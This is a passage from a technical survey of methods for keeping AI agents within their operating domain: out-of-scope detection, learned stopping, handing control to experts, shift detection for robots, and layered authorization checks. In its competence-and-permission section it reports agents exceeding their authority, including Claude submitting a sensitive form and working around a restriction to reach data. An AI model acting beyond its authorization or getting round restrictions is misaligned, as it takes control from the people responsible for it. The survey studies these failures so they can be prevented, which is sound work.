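2. Use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites this activity as a combination of a few patterns from a set of about 16,000. Average over the text, discard patterns that are common in all kinds of text, and keep the ten strongest in each layer.
3. Count how often pattern j in one layer follows pattern i in the layer before.
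4. Score a new text by how unusual its transitions between layers are.

The estimated probability of a transition is

p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD),

where C(i, j) is the number of in-scope texts with that transition, N(i) the total count of transitions from i, and D the number of patterns. The constant α keeps unseen transitions from having a probability of zero. The score is the average of −log p over the transitions in the text, and a high score is a reason to refuse.

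The table compares this method with a baseline that fine-tunes the model on in-scope text and measures how much more probable the new text becomes. Scores are AUROC for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| In-scope texts | Out-of-scope texts | Transitions | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | film reviews | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| One news topic | three other topics | 0.88 to 0.98 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
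| Five kinds of request to an assistant | two other kinds | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 150 kinds of request | requests of no such kind | 0.74 | 0.87 |

The method did much better than the baseline at separating news topics, but worse at separating newsgroup posts from film reviews, which was supposed to be easier. Some of its errors on news are debatable. When the in-scope topic was business, the technology articles it most readily accepted were mainly about company finances, such as Intel's profits.

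It did worst on a test with 150 kinds of request, ranging from banking to mechanical instructions. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to patterns that are too coarse to separate such specific requests. A purpose that covers so many unrelated tasks may also have no common signature to learn. The 9-billion-parameter version reached 0.84 on this test but did worse than the smaller one on all four news topics.

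### Stopping in the middle of a task

A check on the initial request cannot catch problems that arise later in the task. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) therefore describes a learner that imitates an expert and may stop at any step. The method extends PQ learning, which uses labelled training inputs and unlabelled deployment inputs, to sequences of actions.

The learner receives recordings of the expert from two environments. Those from the training environment contain the states (the situations the expert met) and the expert's actions, while those from the new environment contain only the states. For example, a company might have full steering data from its own cars but only dashcam footage of good drivers in another city.

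A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. If H is the number of steps in a full run and τ the step at which the policy stops, the learner has to meet two requirements:

- **Completeness:** in the training environment, the probability that the policy stops before the end, Pr(τ ≤ H), is at most ε.
- **Soundness:** in the new environment, the policy's expected cost before it stops exceeds the expert's expected cost under the same stopping rule by at most ε.

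A policy that stops immediately is sound, and one that never stops is complete, but neither is useful.

The algorithm, SeqRejectron, starts with the version space, which here contains all policies in a chosen class that agree with every recorded action. It picks one as the base policy and several others as validators. The agent follows the base policy until it reaches a state where any validator would act differently, and then it stops.

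Suppose a delivery robot learns from recordings of an expert in a building where every door has a blue line in front of it. "Turn at a door" and "turn at a blue line" both fit the recordings. If the robot uses one rule as its base policy and the other as a validator, it will stop in a new building as soon as it reaches a blue line without a door, because the two rules disagree there. It can do this without identifying which rule the expert followed.

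The version space may contain a huge number of policies, and using all of them as validators could make the robot stop constantly, so the choice of validators matters. The expert's policy is also in the version space. The robot stops too late only if the expert would depart from the base policy before any validator does.

An example with 20 policies drawn at random from the version space shows why a few validators are enough. One policy serves as the expert and the other 19 as validators. In any run, at most one of the 20 can disagree before all the others, so the chance that the expert does so is at most 1 in 20. This bound is an average over random experts, but the minimax theorem, a result from game theory, implies that there is a way to choose validators at random that works for every possible expert. To keep the share of late stops below ρ on the recorded runs, each set needs at most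 1/ρ validators, rounded up. This number does not depend on the length of the task, the number of states or the number of policies.

For deterministic policies, which always give the same action in the same state, the required number of recorded runs is of order

log|Π| / ε²,

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. This ignores logarithmic factors and assumes that the total cost of a run is at most 1. The length of the task does not appear, provided that longer tasks do not require a larger class of policies. Applying the earlier algorithm, Rejectron, separately at each step would multiply the bound by H², which is 250,000 for a task of 500 steps. SeqRejectron avoids this factor because it controls the share of whole runs that go wrong instead of adding up a risk for each step.

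The published worst-case bound still has large constants. For a million policies, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, it requires about two million runs from each environment.

Policies that choose actions at random need a different stopping rule, because two of them can differ slightly at every step without ever clearly disagreeing. Goel, Pei and Wang measure the difference at each state by the squared Hellinger distance,

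d² = 1 − [√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …],

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the two policies give to action i. The agent stops when the sum of these distances for any validator exceeds a budget θ. If the base policy chooses between two actions with probabilities of 50% and 50% and a validator with 60% and 40%, each step adds about 0.005, so a budget of 0.1 runs out after 20 steps. The number of labelled runs in the guarantee now grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, and nobody knows an efficient way to compute the exact rule.

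The guarantees also weaken if no policy in the class matches the expert. If the best policy differs from the expert in a fraction Δ of runs, the bounds include a term of order √Δ. When Δ is 1%, this term is on the order of 10%.

Goel, Pei and Wang tested an approximate version in five simulated tasks, with 30 demonstrations each. When the learner stopped, an expert took over. The table shows how often the expert took over in the training environment. For the new environment, it shows how much the learner and expert together improved on the learner alone, as a fraction of the performance gap between the learner alone and the expert.

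| Task | Change in the new environment | Training runs interrupted | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 2.4% | 99.8% |
| Crazy Climber | harder game mode | 6.2% | 98% |
| Freeway | harder game mode | 2.4% | 89% |
| Space Invaders | harder game mode | 3.5% | 61% |
| BipedalWalker | motors at 40% of their torque | 1.6% | 51% |

These figures include no penalty for using the expert's time, so a learner that hands over to the expert almost immediately could score very well. The theory also doesn't limit how often the learner stops in the new environment, and a large change in environment can make it stop in nearly every run.

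Choosing validators carefully clearly helped only in the pendulum task. There, with 5% of training runs interrupted, it closed 99.8% of the gap, compared with 73% for validators picked at random. In the other four tasks, random validators and a simple rule based on the share of policies that disagree did about as well. Whether the validators could disagree at all mattered more. In BipedalWalker, ordinary copies of the learner closed only 16% of the gap, while validators trained to disagree with the learner on recordings from the new environment closed 51%.

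Some changes produced no useful warning. After a single shove at the start of a BipedalWalker run, stopping did not improve results, because the later states resembled those from training.

A larger obstacle in practice is the need for recordings of the expert in the new environment. If a company wants to put a robot in a factory that has not opened yet, no such recordings exist.

### Handing control to an expert

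Without such recordings, an agent has to decide from its training experience alone when to ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies this in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin is always at the far right in training but can be anywhere in testing. An agent trained on the training levels still jumps over obstacles skilfully, but it often jumps over the coin as well and runs on to the right-hand wall.

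This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterwards. "Run to the right" and "reach the coin" both fit the training levels, just as both of the delivery robot's rules fit its recordings. The agent moves competently, so testing whether it can handle jumps and monsters would not reveal the problem.

Trinh and colleagues trained a second agent on the new levels to act as the mentor. They tried five measures of the first agent's uncertainty about its next action, such as the probability of its most likely action, and let it ask for help when its uncertainty was high. The agent did better with any of these measures than with no help, and about equally well with each. But it rarely asked for help near the coin. It mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin.

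The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, a detector that trains a neural network to map familiar inputs close to a central point and treats distant inputs as unfamiliar. It performed better on the agent's internal features than on the raw image, in which the coin takes up very few pixels. However, asking for help at random, with the same probability at every step, did about as well as the best detector and clearly better than the measures of uncertainty. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work because many of them come early. For example, an agent that asks at 10% of steps has an 88% chance of getting help at least once in the first 20 steps.

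Two further policies tested how much better an agent could do. They learned when to ask for help by training on the new levels, which are the test conditions, so neither is usable in practice. Both far outperformed every other method and even the mentor acting alone. The policy that saw the game image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The policy that saw only the first agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was not. It tended to ask near ledges, where the coin often was.

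This suggests that the agent's features do not represent the coin. During training it could earn the full reward by running right, so it did not need to track the coin. If so, a detector built on these features could not detect that the coin had moved. The evidence is indirect and comes from one game and one training method, but the same problem could affect any agent whose training rewards it for ignoring something that matters later.

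In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended this work to 19 environments, including maze puzzles, video games and robot manipulation. In their benchmark, YRC-Bench, an agent decides at every step whether to act or hand control to an expert, and can take control back. They compared 23 methods and trained and tested more than 2,600 policies.

This benchmark deducts α times the expert's average per-step reward from the agent's reward for every step the expert controls. The final score combines results for several values of α between 0 and 1. At α = 1, an agent that always leaves control to the expert ends up with a reward of roughly zero.

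The agent cannot practise with the expert or see the new environments in advance, so it is hard to choose a threshold. Danesh and colleagues simulate the situation by training a deliberately weak agent on a few of the training tasks and having the original agent act as the expert. They then pick the threshold that works best for this pair. Methods that used this simulation gave the best result in 14 of the 19 environments. This figure may be too favourable, because the researchers left out environments where they could not make the weak agent resemble the original agent closely enough. The simulation also requires a rough idea of how badly the original agent will do in the new environment.

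No method was the best in more than three environments. Asking at random, with a probability tuned in the simulation, again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Measures based on the agent's uncertainty about its actions significantly outperformed Deep SVDD, an out-of-distribution detector, in 10 of the 19 environments. Other detectors might do better, but the result is similar to those for image classifiers, where detectors used alone could be much worse than the network's own confidence.

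Danesh and colleagues also trained policies directly in the test conditions, with access to the expert, to estimate the best achievable score. Current methods often scored far below that estimate, especially in the video games and robot tasks. Choosing thresholds with the true test results instead of the simulation barely helped in most environments, but allowing more complex policies greatly improved scores in 10 of the 19 environments. A single threshold on unfamiliarity or uncertainty therefore seems too simple for deciding when to hand over. The best inputs for the more complex policies usually included the raw observation, not just the agent's internal features, as in CoinRun.

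### Detecting a shift from the robot's own results

Users can also judge whether conditions have changed by how well the agent performs in them. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) counts new conditions as out-of-distribution only if they worsen the robot's expected performance. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it excludes changes that don't affect the robot's success, such as a harmless change in lighting.

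They first train a policy with a guaranteed upper limit on its expected cost under the training distribution. The robot then makes n attempts in the new conditions, and the method reports a harmful shift if

average cost of the n attempts − √(ln(1/δ′) / (2n)) > upper limit.

The square root allows for luck in a small number of attempts. The probability of a false alarm is at most δ + δ′, where δ is the chance that the upper limit is wrong. A similar test, also with a chosen error rate, can indicate that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. If neither test succeeds, the answer is "unknown".

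In one experiment, a robot arm learned to grasp 500 simulated mugs, with a failed grasp scored as 1 and a successful one as 0. The upper limit was 0.1, with δ = 1%. When Farid and colleagues replaced the mugs with bowls, the method detected a shift after four attempts in simulation and three with a real arm. It gave no alarm for ordinary mugs. A small deterioration takes many more attempts to detect. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the formula requires about 10 attempts if half of them fail and about 160 if a fifth of them do.

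Like certification by testing, this method needs results, so it cannot detect a problem before the robot's first attempt. A graded penalty can still give a warning before a serious failure. For one drone, the penalty rose as it came within a set distance of an obstacle, such as 500 millimetres, so near misses counted even without a collision. In simulation, two standard detectors based on the network's outputs found harmful changes about as well as this method, but they also raised alarms for changes that did not affect the drone's performance.

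Because the method judges the average cost, it can also miss a robot's failures on one rare type of mug.

### Competence and permission

An agent may be good at something it is not allowed to do. Suppose a customer-service agent has learned from thousands of examples to issue refunds of any size, but company rules let it refund at most £100 without approval. A £5,000 refund lies inside both its training support and its competence region, yet the agent should not issue one without approval. The same agent might be allowed to reply in Icelandic but do so badly. Even an accurate estimate of competence therefore cannot replace a list of permissions, and the list does not show which permitted actions the agent will get right.

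*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a language-model agent's authority to act from its technical capabilities, which depend on its model, tools and credentials, and from its assigned role, which usually comes from a prompt. Neither the capabilities nor the role gives the agent authority. An agent told to work as a research analyst, for example, may still be able to place a financial order.

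Access controls can block some forbidden actions, but they are usually too coarse. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studies agents that share computer systems but have separate responsibilities. The problem is that the system may allow an agent to take actions outside its assigned job. For example, an agent responsible for a website might restart a database that another agent looks after. The restart involves no attack or stolen password, and the system records it as a normal action. Tightening the controls to allow only the actions that belong to each agent's job is difficult because assignments can change every hour, while permissions change slowly.

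This also happens outside experiments. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) bases its tests on 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions, although neither the user nor the agent had malicious aims. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude model submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data. These cases had minimal real-world impact.

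Some actions that exceed an agent's authority take considerable skill, such as finding a way around a restriction. A more capable agent can have a larger competence region, and so more ways to exceed its authority. A boundary drawn around competence would not stop these actions, because the agent can do them competently.

### Writing down an operating domain

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that language-model agents need a certified operating domain, similar to the operational design domains of aviation and road vehicles. This domain covers the physical surroundings, the available sensors, context such as the time of day, rules about authority, and social norms such as privacy. It therefore includes what the agent is permitted to do as well as conditions that affect its competence.

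They propose three checks at different stages:

1. Before the agent observes its surroundings, a check compares its plan with the user's intentions and the applicable rules.
2. Before it acts, another check estimates the state of the world and decides whether this state lies inside the certified domain. It can also restrict the agent's tools, its freedom to act and the number of steps it may take before the next check.
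3. While it acts, a monitor watches its movements and corrects or stops them if necessary.

In the paper's example, a care worker asks a robot to visit three rooms. Staff have closed one of them for a medical procedure, so the second check removes that room from the plan. A corridor is dimly lit but still within the domain, so the robot may use it at reduced speed.

They mainly argue that no single check can do all this, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. A check on the user's request cannot detect that someone will step into the corridor a minute later. This is a good reason to keep checking during a task. The stronger claim, that at least three layers are needed, depends on how they divide safety into three properties. If a single component repeats its checks as new information arrives, they count it as containing the three stages, so it is hard to see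 what evidence could count against the claim.

The three checks also give a simple limit on risk. If they hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then all three hold together with a probability of at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

If each is 99%, this is 97%. If a robot carried out 30 independent tasks at exactly this level, it would complete all of them safely only 40% of the time.

Nobody yet knows how to estimate these probabilities well for language-model agents. Standard methods need independent observations, but each step an agent takes depends on the previous ones. Replacing the underlying model means estimating the probabilities again from new runs. When the same language model carries out several of the checks, one fault can affect them all. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and also that a system could meet its safety guarantee by blocking every action. Their proposal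 does not yet cover agents that work together.

Writing down the domain is at least as hard. Developers can list rooms, lighting levels and permitted hours for a care robot, but it is much less clear which variables to list for an agent that works with text and software. A missing variable can also go unnoticed, like ice in the aviation example.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) shows the problem in a single industry. It describes an agent's domain by factors including the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. The researchers list 52 candidate use cases in nine lines of business and still call the list preliminary. They describe the domain as an "open set", unlike the other three parts of their assessment. They also want the agent to recognise when a request or situation lies outside its assessed domain, and then to stop, refuse or ask for help.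 This again requires a detector, which is subject to the false acceptances and false refusals measured in the experiments with games and off-topic questions.

Parts of a domain are easier to specify. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) separates the actions an agent may take from the subjects it may reason about, and also lists safety properties and regulatory rules. A developer knows which tools the agent has and can list the permitted ones, cap the size of a payment or require approval after 50 steps, all without a complete list of situations. Such limits reduce the damage an error can do, but a permitted payment below the cap can still go to the wrong person.
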